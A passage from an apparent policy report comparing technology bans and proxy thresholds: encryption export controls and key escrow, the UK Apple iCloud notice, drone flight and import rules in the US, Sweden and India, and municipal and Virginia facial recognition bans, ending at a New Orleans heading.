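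In 1993 the American government tried to reconcile strong encryption with wiretapping by introducing the Clipper chip, which used encryption designed by the NSA to protect telephone calls. Government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into two halves, and release the halves for authorised wiretaps. Using the chip was voluntary, and few people wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could trick the chip into encrypting a call without giving the police a working way in. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, identifies Clipper as the start of the key escrow policy that American diplomats then urged on other countries.

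Late in 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose export rules the government later applied to AI models. The new policy rewarded companies for building in escrow. They could export products with keys of any length if the products allowed key recovery, but could export 56-bit products without it only if they promised to develop a recovery system within two years. In May 1997 the department began allowing longer keys without recovery for bank transactions.

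The government dropped the promise in September 1998. From that December, companies could export 56-bit products almost anywhere under a *license exception*, which required a single technical review of each product instead of a licence for each sale. They could also export products with 128-bit or longer keys to banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries, and to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

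A rule of 14 January 2000 extended this treatment to almost everyone. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption with any key length to non-government users in every country not under sanctions. They could also sell retail products, meaning those the public could easily buy and install, to foreign governments. In October 2000 companies were allowed to export to any buyer in the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they notified the government.

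Licensing officials were already approving most applications to export encryption before the new rule. In fiscal 1999 they processed 1,749 applications, approved 1,517, denied 20 (about 1 in 90) and returned 212 without a decision, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). The approved sales were worth about $3.7 billion. In fiscal 2000, most of which came under the new rule, applications fell by 37% to 1,094, and officials denied 9, according to the bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

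These figures do not capture the full effect of the controls, because a company that expected a refusal would not usually apply, and many companies had already weakened their products to avoid the process. They do show that by 1999 the controls worked as a licensing system for most applicants, although encryption had been on the Munitions List only three years earlier and exporting it without permission was still a crime.

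### Why a fixed key length went out of date

Key length was a *proxy threshold*, a measurable quantity that the law uses in place of the danger it is meant to limit. The danger was that criminals and hostile states would send messages that American or French agencies could not read. Officials could not measure that directly, so they used the number of bits in the key instead. The ideal limit would allow keys long enough to protect a customer's credit card from thieves but short enough for an intelligence agency to break. Legislators have since used the computing power that goes into training AI models in the same way.

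That gap closed quickly. In January 1999 RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, offered a prize for finding a 56-bit DES key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine it had built for the purpose, and volunteers contributed thousands of ordinary computers over the internet. Together they tested up to 245 billion keys a second and found the key in about 22 hours, on the day of Jospin's announcement.

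There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and trying them all at 245 billion a second takes 4.5 seconds. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, times as many keys, and trying them all takes 3.4 days. On average a searcher finds the key halfway through, but the prize winners found theirs sooner. The table gives the times for the other limits that governments used, and for a machine a thousand times faster.

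| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at 245 billion a second | Time at 1,000 times that speed | Where the limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 4.5 seconds | less than 0.01 seconds | Free use in France, 1996–1999; usual limit for American exports until 1996 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 3.4 days | 5 minutes | American exports with a promise of key recovery from 1996, and without it from 1998 |
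| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2.4 years | 21 hours | Mass-market products under the 1998 Wassenaar agreement |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4.4 × 10^19 years | 4.4 × 10^16 years | Free use in France, 1999–2004 |

If computers double in speed every 18 months, a key of fixed length loses the equivalent of one bit of protection in that time. A 56-bit key would then take 24 years to become as weak as a 40-bit key is now. Officials could raise the limit, but they were slow to do so. The American government freed 56-bit exports in September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine, working on its own, had broken a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. France still had a 40-bit limit when a personal computer costing about $1,500 could break a 40-bit key.

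Raising the limit far enough to avoid this problem defeats its purpose. No eavesdropper can search through all possible 128-bit keys, so a government that permits them has given up trying to read messages this way. A longer key also costs the user almost nothing, so expense does not keep people below the limit, as it might with a limit on the size of a machine. Jospin's 128-bit limit therefore came close to lifting the ban completely, though it looked like a higher threshold. The French statute of 2004 dropped the limit on key length.

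### Why both governments gave way

Electronic commerce was probably the main reason both governments relaxed their rules. The United States first made exceptions for customers who needed encryption to handle money, starting with banks and then adding insurers and online merchants. French ministers also cited electronic commerce when they reversed their policy. The controls burdened businesses, while the benefits went to intelligence agencies, which could not describe them in public. In the United States, a House bill to free most exports had 258 co-sponsors, more than half the chamber. Two committees rewrote it to allow strict controls, and the full House never voted on it. As with recombinant DNA, officials changed the rules while Congress was still arguing.

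The American export controls became harder to justify because people could get strong encryption from countries that did not restrict it, which is known as *foreign availability*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center found that most countries did not restrict encryption within their borders and that some American companies had moved their encryption work to countries such as Switzerland. Anyone with an internet connection could download strong encryption programs. In his 1996 order, President Clinton acknowledged that foreign products might be just as good but told officials that they did not have to take this into account.

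The government could reasonably answer that a few large companies, many of them American, supplied much of the world's encryption, so controls on them could still have a large effect. A determined criminal could find PGP in 1993, but most people used whatever came with their browser or email program, and that was usually weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposed the controls, agreed that they were the biggest obstacle to the spread of encryption. Encryption had been available abroad since at least 1991, so that alone can't explain why governments gave way in 1999. The growth of online business explains the timing better.

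The courts added pressure but did not permanently strike down the export controls. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish the source code of an encryption program, the text that programmers write and read. He argued that code is speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. A federal court agreed, and in May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on grounds as vague as national security, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. The dissenting judge thought people used such code mostly to protect their communications and seldom to express ideas.

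The government announced its broad relaxation four months after that ruling. Two weeks later the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and in January 2000 it returned the case to the original judges to consider the new rules. The Commerce Department then told Bernstein that he could post his code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case after officials told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to put programs on his website. He lost in 1998, but in April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit revived his claim, holding that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code.

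The Sixth Circuit ruled on Junger's appeal three months after the new rules came out, so the ruling did not cause them. Bernstein's victory may have hurried them, and it probably explains why the January 2000 rule was more lenient on source code than the September 1999 proposal. The relaxations of 1996 to 1998 did not depend on any appeal court. Another judge had upheld the controls against the engineer Phil Karn, who could export a book of encryption code but not a diskette with the same code on it.

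Key escrow, the compromise that the French and American governments had both relied on, failed. It was meant to allow strong encryption that the police could still read, but someone had to run the stores of keys, pay for them and protect them from thieves, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product whose keys were available to the American government. In December 1998 the United States asked the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to favour products with key recovery, but the other members refused. The members agreed to lift controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits and to close a loophole that had let countries export mass-market software with keys of any length. Six weeks later France, a member of the group, abandoned escrow at home.

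The Bureau of Export Administration warned throughout that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their plans. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how much intelligence they lost when the controls ended, so the commercial gains do not show whether governments were right to end them. Agencies looked for other ways to access encrypted information. The Electronic Privacy Information Center noted that governments were increasing surveillance budgets as they relaxed encryption rules. Jospin promised to strengthen the state's technical capabilities, and an Australian report recommended letting agencies hack into computers under a court order.

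Encryption is still on the U.S. Commerce Department's control list, but most commercial products are exported under a license exception known as ENC. Companies still need licenses to sell to embargoed countries and to sell some products to foreign governments. In 2021 the department stopped requiring people who publish encryption source code to notify it, unless the code uses non-standard methods.

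### New demands for access

Since 2022, governments in Europe have been arguing over products rather than key length. Many messaging services now use *end-to-end encryption*, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that runs the service can't read the messages and has nothing useful to give the police. A court order to the user, like the French one, still works if the police know who the user is and have that person present, but it doesn't help them read the messages secretly.

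In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to look for images of child sexual abuse. Supporters argued that abusers would otherwise share such images without risk, and that software could check each image on the sender's phone before the phone encrypted it. Opponents replied that software able to search everyone's messages for one kind of content could be made to search for others, and that false alarms would expose innocent people. The European Parliament decided in November 2023 that the law should not cover end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states did not agree on a position until 26 November 2025, when they settled on a version that would let companies continue to scan voluntarily but would not require it. They could then negotiate with the Parliament. In June 2025 the Commission had also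 published a plan for police access to data, in which it promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026.

Britain has gone further under an existing law. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a *technical capability notice*, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage service. Apple normally encrypts what people store in iCloud but keeps the keys, so it can comply with a warrant. With the feature on, only the customer's own devices hold the keys to most of the data, including phone backups and photos. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers in the month of the report.

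Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, said the order could harm Americans' privacy, and President Trump compared it to something China would do (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). Britain reportedly withdrew the order and issued another that covered only British users. Apple has gone back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, to challenge the narrower order (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International have brought their own case.

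The government refused for almost two years to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected its argument that confirmation would damage national security. The judges noted that newspapers had already reported the story with help from government sources, and stated that Apple had received a notice. This was the first time a British court had publicly confirmed such an order against the government's wishes, according to *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (Keenan and Basri, 2026). The judges agreed that the notice's contents should remain secret and did not decide whether the notice is lawful.

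The UK government compares the power to a search warrant. Its spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should decide such matters. The spokesperson added that the notice only requires Apple to maintain help it has given the police for years. Apple replies that it has never built a way into its products for governments and never will. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple argues that the Act does not let the government control which security features a company may offer, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. Critics of such access argue that criminals could use the same weakness as the police.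 The French data protection authority opposed hidden access and master keys in 2016 because they would weaken security for everyone.

If the British order works as Apple and the press describe it, it is in one respect stricter than the French rule that replaced the ban. France punishes a person who refuses to unlock particular data, while the order stops a company from offering any customer in Britain a product that the company itself cannot unlock. This is a technology ban on one feature, and the government imposed it by secret order without a vote in Parliament. But as far as the public knows, it applies only to Apple, and a British resident can still encrypt files with other software before storing them in iCloud.

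In late November 2026, new British customers still could not turn the feature on. Apple had told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but had not set a date. The tribunal expects to hear arguments in the first half of 2027 on whether the notice is lawful.

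## Drones: from grounding commercial flights to licensing kinds of flight

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Someone steers it by radio from the ground, or software flies it along a set route. French and American officials had used key length to decide which encryption was too dangerous to allow. For nine years, American rules on small drones depended on whether anyone was paying the pilot, which has even less to do with danger than key length does.

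### Who could fly after 2007

In February 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, stated in *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* that nobody could fly a drone without specific authority. Public bodies such as the border patrol could apply for a certificate for their flights, and the FAA had issued more than 50 of these in two years. Companies needed an airworthiness certificate, like the owner of any other aircraft. The only kind available for drones was experimental, which allowed research, crew training or market surveys but not flying for pay, and the FAA had issued five.

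Hobbyists needed no permission. The FAA treated a 1981 advice leaflet on model aeroplanes as their authority to fly. The leaflet suggested that they stay below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and away from schools and hospitals. The notice added that some companies had been mistakenly relying on the same leaflet, which did not cover business flights.

Under this report's definitions, the 2007 policy banned one very broad class of uses, not the technology, since anyone could fly a drone for fun. For companies it worked much like a technology ban, because it blocked even harmless uses that nobody had foreseen.

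The policy had a safety argument behind it. Pilots of small planes avoid collisions largely by looking out of the window, and a drone has nobody on board to look. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, had pressed the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of their airspace, according to AOPA's *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007). Whether a flight was paid was also a tolerable guide to its risk when hobbyists mostly flew over club fields and paid flights were likely to be over towns. It became a poor guide around 2013, when shops began selling ready-to-fly camera drones to the public.

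By 2014 the distinction between hobby and commercial flights looked odd, because the aircraft, height and route might be identical. In June of that year the FAA published examples of both. A person could photograph a house from the air for her own album, but an estate agent could not take the same photograph for a listing. A hobby gardener could fly over his vegetables to see if they needed water, but a commercial farmer could not. The FAA replied that Congress had drawn the line, since a 2012 law protected model aircraft only when people flew them for hobby or recreation (DroneLife, 2014).

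### The Pirker case

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a five-pound powered glider around the University of Virginia campus in Charlottesville, filming as he went. The FAA alleged that a communications company had paid him, that he had flown through a tunnel with cars in it, and that a person on a pavement had to dodge the glider. In 2013 it demanded a $10,000 penalty for careless or reckless flying, a charge that did not require it to prove he had broken the rule against paid flights.

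Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that hears appeals against FAA penalties. He argued that the regulations for "aircraft" covered only aircraft with people in them. On 6 March 2014 an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, agreed and dismissed the case. According to the National Association of Realtors, whose members wanted aerial photographs, Geraghty held that none of the existing federal definitions covered a model aircraft. He also treated the 2007 notice as a policy statement that did not bind the public, because the FAA had not followed the procedure for making regulations.

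Law360's *Ruling on Drone Regulation is Only Minor Setback for FAA* (2014) was a fairly accurate forecast. The FAA appealed the day after the ruling, and in November the full National Transportation Safety Board reversed the judge. Under *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), "aircraft" includes any device used for flight, so the rule against reckless flying applied to Pirker's glider. As Lawfare explained, the Board sent the case back for a decision on whether he had flown recklessly. Pirker settled for $1,100 in January 2015 without admitting a violation.

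The case therefore never settled whether the 2007 notice could forbid paid flights, and many people flew for money anyway. The FAA mostly responded with warnings. In August 2015, its *Education, Compliance, and Enforcement of Unauthorized Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operators* (2015) gave inspectors guidance on contacting and educating people who flew without authority. But two months later the FAA proposed a $1.9 million fine against SkyPan, an aerial photography company, for 65 flights over Chicago and New York, and SkyPan ultimately paid $200,000.

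### Thousands of exemptions, then a rule

Section 333 of the 2012 law let the government make exceptions to its own policy. Before the FAA had finished writing general rules, the Secretary of Transportation could decide that particular drones were safe to fly, based on their size, weight and speed and how close they would come to airports and crowds. On 25 September 2014 the FAA used Section 333 to exempt six film and television production companies. Their pilots had to hold a licence for crewed aircraft, keep the drone in sight and fly only over a closed set.

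Other companies then asked for the same treatment. In 2015 the FAA began to issue summary approvals for applications that resembled earlier ones, and gave every exemption holder blanket permission to fly up to 200 feet, which it raised to 400 feet a year later. By August 2016 it had granted more than 5,000 exemptions, an average of over 200 a month. Officials still had to write to each company individually, although by then the letters contained largely the same conditions. The formal policy had not changed. AIN's *FAA Reissues Order on Drones* (2015) reports that the agency repeated in July 2015 that nobody could fly without specific authority.

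Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations turned those conditions into a general rule on 29 August 2016, eleven months after the date by which Congress had wanted drones integrated into the airspace. A paid pilot no longer needed an exemption if the flight met certain conditions:

- the drone weighed less than 55 pounds (25 kg), flew no higher than 400 feet and no faster than 100 miles an hour;
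- the pilot or an observer could see it, in daylight or twilight;
- it did not fly over people who had nothing to do with the flight;
- the pilot had permission from air traffic control for airspace around busy airports;
- the pilot was at least 16 and had passed a written test for a remote pilot certificate.

Companies could apply for waivers from these conditions. In 2021, the FAA amended the rule to allow some flights over people and at night. The FAA also began to require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) lists as one of the agency's main achievements.

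Paid drone flights are now legal, but they still fall under different rules from hobby flights. The 2012 law had forbidden the FAA to make new rules for model aircraft, so from 2016 a paid pilot had to pass an exam and a hobbyist with the same drone did not. In May 2017 a federal appeals court even struck down the requirement that hobbyists register their drones. Congress restored registration that December and repealed the ban on new rules for model aircraft in 2018. Since 2021 hobbyists have had to take a short free test.

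### Accidents and near misses

The FAA collects reports from pilots and control towers of drones seen where they should not be. It received 874 from February to September 2015 and 1,274 in the same months of 2016. Part 107 was in force for only the last month of the 2016 period, so it can't explain the rise. Hobbyists were buying drones in large numbers at the time.

Drone sightings are weak evidence, because a pilot has only a second or two to tell a drone from a bird or a balloon. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists and opposed regulating them, reviewed 764 early reports and found that only 27 described a near miss. Later figures are more worrying. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed near misses around the 30 busiest American airports, reported by airline crews to a voluntary NASA database over the previous decade. Drones were involved in 122 of the 240.

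Confirmed collisions between civilian drones and crewed aircraft are rare, and by the middle of 2025 none had killed anyone in the United States. In September 2017 a drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island and dented a rotor blade. Its owner, a hobbyist, had flown it about two and a half miles away and did not know about the collision until investigators found him. In January 2025 a drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over the Los Angeles fires and put the plane out of service for several days. The drone's pilot was also a hobbyist and had lost sight of it.

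The two best-documented American collisions thus came from the group that the 2007 policy had allowed to fly, and both pilots had broken the line-of-sight rule. This suggests that whether the pilot was paid was a bad way to sort risky flights from safe ones, and that line of sight is a better one. The safety of commercial flying is harder to judge because nobody records how many hours small drones fly, so there is no accident rate to compare. Commercial pilots have also flown under the limits of Part 107, so their record is weak evidence about the safety of flights beyond the pilot's sight.

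### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Delivery companies and firms that inspect pipelines stand to earn the most from flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds disaster relief, where the search area may stretch for dozens of miles. Companies still have to ask for permission case by case, as film-makers did in 2014. In November 2026, the FAA authorised the drone maker Skyways to fly from a Shell site in Louisiana to one of Shell's platforms in the Gulf (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*).

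The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It would license organisations. The person supervising a flight would not need a pilot certificate, because the FAA expects software to do most of the flying (DroneXL, 2025). The table compares the proposal with the earlier regimes.

| | 2007 policy | Section 333 exemptions, 2014–16 | Part 107, from 2016 | Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
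| Who may fly for pay | Nobody | Companies with an individual exemption | Anyone who meets the conditions | Organisations with a permit or certificate |
| Pilot's qualification | Not applicable | Licence for crewed aircraft | Written test | No pilot certificate |
| Heaviest drone | Not applicable | Usually 55 lb, with some heavier exceptions | 55 lb | 1,320 lb (600 kg) |
| Must someone see the drone? | Not applicable | Yes | Yes, unless the FAA waives it | No |

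More than 3,000 people and organisations commented on the proposed rule, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), and the fiercest argument is about which aircraft must give way. Today a small drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed plane that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to the drone, with exceptions around airports, in the busiest airspace and over the densest cities. Drone companies face the problem that their drones can easily avoid planes that broadcast their position but may not detect those that don't. Private pilots reply that they can't give way to something too small to see.

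President Trump ordered a final rule by 1 February 2026, but the FAA missed that date. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to the dispute over right of way rather than to slow officials. The agency reopened comments on that question in January and sent its final text for White House review on 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline in a 2024 statute. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

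### Sweden and India

In Sweden a court created the ban by interpreting a law that was not written for drones. On 21 October 2016 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a camera on a drone was a surveillance camera, because the pilot did not operate it from the spot where it was filming. The same day, it ruled that cameras on car dashboards and bicycle handlebars were not surveillance cameras. Anyone who wanted to fly a camera drone now needed a permit from a county board, which would weigh the need for surveillance against the privacy of the people below. Wedding photographers and farmers would have struggled to argue that they needed surveillance, and the law made no exception for journalists.

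The drone industry warned that thousands of jobs were at risk. Parliament had never chosen the ban, so no minister had to defend it, and the government quickly drafted an amendment. From 1 August 2017, nine months after the ban began, the surveillance law applied to camera drones only when a public authority was flying them. Private fliers still had to obey data protection law.

India's ban was the broadest of the three. On 7 October 2014 its civil aviation regulator announced that, until it had written rules, no individual or private organisation could launch a drone "for any purpose whatsoever". The moratorium included hobby flights and lasted just over four years. The first rules took effect on 1 December 2018 and sorted drones into five weight classes, from under 250 grams to over 150 kg. For all but the smallest, India adopted a "no permission, no take-off" principle, under which the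 drone's software had to keep the motors from starting until a government website had approved the flight.

Few manufacturers built drones that could do this, so legal flying remained difficult. The government tightened the paperwork again in March 2021 but reversed course within months. Its Drone Rules of August 2021 cut the forms from 25 to 5 and the types of fee from 72 to 4, and allowed flights in most airspace below 400 feet without prior permission. India's ban formally ended in 2018, but for most people who wanted to fly, it lasted in practice until 2021.

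### Restrictions on foreign-made drones

While the FAA was making it easier to fly drones, other parts of the American government were making drones harder to buy. DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest drone maker and dominates the American market. Officials worry that its drones could send pictures of sensitive sites to the Chinese government, or that a software update could disable them all at once. In December 2019 Congress barred the armed forces from buying Chinese drones, and in 2023 it extended the ban to all federal agencies.

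The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve new radio devices, including drones, before companies can sell them in the United States. For national security reasons, it may not approve equipment on its Covered List. On 22 December 2025 it added to that list every drone made outside the United States, along with critical components such as batteries and motors. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) cites the danger of spying and sabotage, and the need for a domestic industry that could supply the country in wartime. Earlier entries mostly named companies, but this one goes by place of production. It therefore covers French and Taiwanese drones too, although the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says that most people understand China to be the target.

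The listing blocks only new models. Shops can still sell models the FCC approved earlier, and owners can keep flying them. The FCC has since both loosened and tightened the restrictions.

| Date | What the FCC did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Exempted drones that the Pentagon had vetted, and drones with enough American content, for a year | Looser |
| March 2026 | Added an exemption for devices with individual "conditional approvals" | Looser |
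| May 2026 | Allowed software updates for existing foreign drones until 2029 | Looser |
| June 2026 | Exempted toy drones | Looser |
| 17 July 2026 | Proposed ending sales of already approved equipment from nine companies | Tighter |
| 21 July 2026 | Extended the January exemptions to 2028 and removed the expiry date from conditional approvals | Looser |
| 21 July 2026 | Proposed ending sales of foreign "military-grade" drones, including already approved models | Tighter |

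The toy exemption in the FCC (2026) notice covers only drones that weigh up to 150 grams, fly for no more than ten minutes and have no camera, satellite navigation or internet connection. The "military-grade" category in the July proposal is wider. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, it includes drones that fly in swarms, but also drones with thermal cameras or laser mapping and any that weigh 55 pounds or more. Surveyors and fire departments use such equipment every day. Popa (2026) reported in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* that the proposal would apply to DJI models already on sale. Neither July proposal would ground a drone that someone has already bought.

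DJI challenged the listing in court in February 2026. The FCC (2026) asked the judges to dismiss the case as premature because only its staff had acted, not the full commission. DJI (2026) replied that the order had forced it to stop selling new products immediately. DJI did better in a separate case about a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. In August an appeals court found that the Pentagon had given no public reason for part of its case and sent the matter back to a lower court. DroneLife (2026) pointed out that this ruling leaves the FCC's restrictions in place.

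### Origin and purpose

The FCC's ban may not weaken as the ban on commercial flights did, despite five sets of exemptions in seven months. Each Section 333 exemption from the ban on commercial flights produced another company flying safely for pay, which made that ban harder to defend. Companies get a conditional approval under the FCC's ban by promising to move production to the United States, so each approval serves the ban's purpose. A company that has built an American factory to qualify will also want its foreign competitors kept out.

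American software companies lost sales because of the export controls on encryption, and they lobbied until the controls were lifted. The import ban on drones instead protects American drone makers. The availability of foreign products also undermined the encryption controls, whereas the drone ban is meant to keep foreign products out. The FCC says that more than $4 billion has gone into American drone and related companies since December 2025, though some of it would probably have come without the ban. Users bear the cost, which is modest for now because they can keep their old drones and buy older models.

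Enforcement is easier in one way, because the FCC can stop a product when it needs radio approval, while the FAA had to catch individual pilots in fields and city streets. But makers can disguise where a drone comes from. In July 2026 the FCC began its first revocation proceeding against a drone company, Odyssey Robot, which it accused of falsely claiming American production. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* reports that the nine companies in the July proposal are suspected of reselling foreign hardware under other brands.

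A drone's country of origin is as crude a guide to the danger it poses in the air as whether its pilot was paid. A smuggler can fly an American drone into a prison yard as easily as a Chinese one. Origin is a better guide to the risk of spying by a manufacturer, but a ban on drones from all foreign countries is much too broad for that purpose, and the exemptions have begun to sort drones by what they can do. Part 108 may add another restriction by origin, since the FAA proposed to accept only drones made in the United States or in countries whose drone approvals it has agreed to recognise.

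India also loosened its rules on flying drones while restricting imports. In February 2022, six months after its Drone Rules, it banned imports of finished drones except for research, defence and security, but kept allowing imports of parts so that Indian companies could assemble their own.

Between 2019 and 2025, American restrictions on drones by country of origin spread from the armed forces to all federal agencies, and then to new models for any buyer. In 2026 the FCC has exempted several groups of drones but has also proposed to stop sales of some models it had already approved. The FCC's listing is less than a year old, and drone users have not yet felt most of its effects. They will feel more of them as the approved DJI models wear out or go out of production, and a fire department that needs a replacement has to choose from the exempt list.

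## Facial recognition: city bans and the European prohibition

Most bans on facial recognition targeted a particular use from the start. American cities barred their own police and officials from identifying people by their faces, but shops, airports and phone owners could keep using the technology. New Orleans and Virginia both lifted their bans within two years, though Virginia's has since come back. These reversals are surprising if bans decay because they block harmless uses, since a ban aimed at one worrying use should then last longer.

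### Three ways to match a face

A facial recognition program turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two such lists are. If the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the program reports a match. *Verification* compares a face with one stored record, as when a phone checks whether its owner is holding it. *Identification* compares a face with many records to find out who someone is, as when a detective searches a million police mugshots for a face from a shop's security camera. In *live identification*, cameras scan everyone who walks past and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watch list.

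The risk of a false match grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose that a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A thief who picks up a phone then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. A detective's search of a million photos would return about ten innocent people. If 20,000 people a day walk past a camera linked to a watch list of 250 names, the program makes 5 million comparisons and sends about 50 false alerts a day. A stricter threshold would cut the false alerts but miss more of the people the police want.

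### San Francisco's phones

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The city had begun rethinking its surveillance policy after the false arrest of a driver, Denise Green, according to Mehrotra's *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019). A licence-plate reader had caused that mistake. The ordinance made it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information obtained from it, but did not apply to private businesses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019).

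The ban applied to a narrow group, but it forbade so much that it caused trouble within months, because city employees carried iPhones that could be unlocked by face. In December 2019 San Francisco's legislators voted unanimously to exempt devices that a department needs and whose facial recognition it cannot remove. Smart Cities Dive reported that departments had to look for alternatives before buying such a device. Employees still could not use the feature, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco officials revise ban, forget government devices have in-built facial recognition*. The amendment did not change the ban on surveillance.

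The ban that Portland, Oregon, passed in September 2020 avoided the problem by allowing city staff to unlock their devices by face. It also went further than San Francisco's. From January 2021 it covered private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants, and let people sue a business that broke it.

San Francisco's police had tested a mugshot search for 90 days from January 2019, and they dismantled its servers when the city's ban took effect that July, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019). But officers could still ask other agencies to run searches. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that they had done so at least five times since the ban, without finding a match. A police spokesperson said that these requests had broken the ordinance. Officers in Austin, Texas, which had also banned the technology,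 received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring department. These numbers are small for cities of that size, but they include only searches that left a record.

### Virginia: a ban, a permit and a ban again

From 1 July 2021, Virginia banned local and campus police from using facial recognition unless a later statute expressly authorised it. The State Police could keep using it (Electronic Privacy Information Center, *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition*, 2021). Eight months after the ban began, legislators voted to replace it. The replacement had the support of both parties and of every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus, according to *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell the technology.

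The new law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), listed 14 permitted uses, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a body. Police could not use a match to justify a search or arrest warrant, but a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. The law also barred police from tracking an identified person in public in real time. Running a search for a purpose not on the list was a crime, and a department had to dismiss an operator who did it twice.

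*Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), a report by the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, found that no local or campus police department had reported a search in 2023 or 2024. State officials then surveyed 199 departments and got 154 usable replies. Only three departments said they had used the technology. Two had not reported it because they wanted to protect current investigations, and the third did not know that it had to report. Of the 151 that had not used it, 132 had never considered it, most often because they lacked the money or the idea had never come up. Only a few cited the paperwork.

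This makes it hard to believe that Virginia changed course because its police badly needed the technology. Dave (2022) reported for Reuters that rising crime and lobbying by developers were putting bans under pressure across the country. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) quotes supporters in Virginia arguing that officers already compared photographs by eye and that software would only make this faster. The 2021 ban had also invited legislators to write such a law, which probably helped.

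The 2022 law was set to expire on 1 July 2026, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a digest of new laws for police and prosecutors, lists no replacement. Campus police are back under the 2021 wording, as the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows. The expired law had amended the section on local police in the same way, so the ban should bind them again too. The State Police now have fewer restrictions, because the 2021 ban never covered them and the conditions they had to follow from 2022 have lapsed. They stopped using their own system in March 2024, so this has little practical effect for now.

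An expiry date determines which rule applies if legislators do nothing. Virginia attached one to its permission to use facial recognition, so inaction restored the ban. California attached one to its ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, which ended in January 2023 after legislators did not renew it.

### New Orleans

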